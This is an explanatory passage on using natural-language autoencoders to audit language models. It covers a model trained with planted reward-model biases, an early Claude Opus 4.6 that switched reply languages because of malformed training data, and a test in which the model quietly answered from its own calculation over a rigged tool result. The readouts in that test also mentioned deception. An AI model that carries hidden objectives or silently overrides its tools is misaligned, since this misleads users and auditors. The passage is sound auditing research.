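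These findings go beyond the labels, since Claude's summaries of general text are very unlikely to have mentioned the Oxford study. But the NLA began as a copy of the suspicious model, so it inherited information from the invented documents and might have taken the study's name from that information instead of from the activation. This matters less than usual, because the information came from the model under audit and the auditor would still learn something true about that model. The researchers could test whether the activation itself contained the information by running the same NLA on activations from an ordinary copy of Haiku 3.5.

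The choice of layer also mattered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer where earlier research had found a representation of reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer named some of the individual biases but did not mention reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have earlier research to guide the choice of layer. The NLA mainly connected the biases the auditor had found to their common cause, and did not help the auditor find significantly more of them.

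### Behaviour that nobody had planted

In all of these tests, the people running the test already knew about the behaviour that the tool's labels didn't describe. In a real audit, it may be that nobody knows about the behaviour, so the auditor has to treat the readout as a hypothesis and look for other evidence.

The best example comes from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in another language to messages written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to these conversations. In one that ended with a reply in Russian, the readouts suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian.

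The user's mention of vodka does not seem to explain this, because references to Russian appeared in the readouts before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five conversations they then examined, the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and references to that language appeared in the readouts well before the model began to use it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA was not mentioning foreign languages at random.

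The early references to the language made the researchers suspect the training data. If someone had translated prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, the model would have learned to look for signs of a user's "real" language in English text. The researchers searched the data and found such examples.

The malformed examples make the explanation much more likely because they exist independently of the NLA and of anyone's interpretation of its readouts. Only retraining the model without them could show directly that they caused the behaviour. The researchers already knew that the model switched languages, so the NLA did not discover the behaviour, but it helped them find a likely cause that they had not known to look for.

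In another case from the same audit, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 told the user 491. The NLA's readouts suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and used that instead of the tool's result. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much different internal features contribute to an output. They found that features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool had returned anything, and that these features influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

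Some of the readouts also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive the user. An auditor who already suspected deception could have quoted those readouts as proof and investigated no further.
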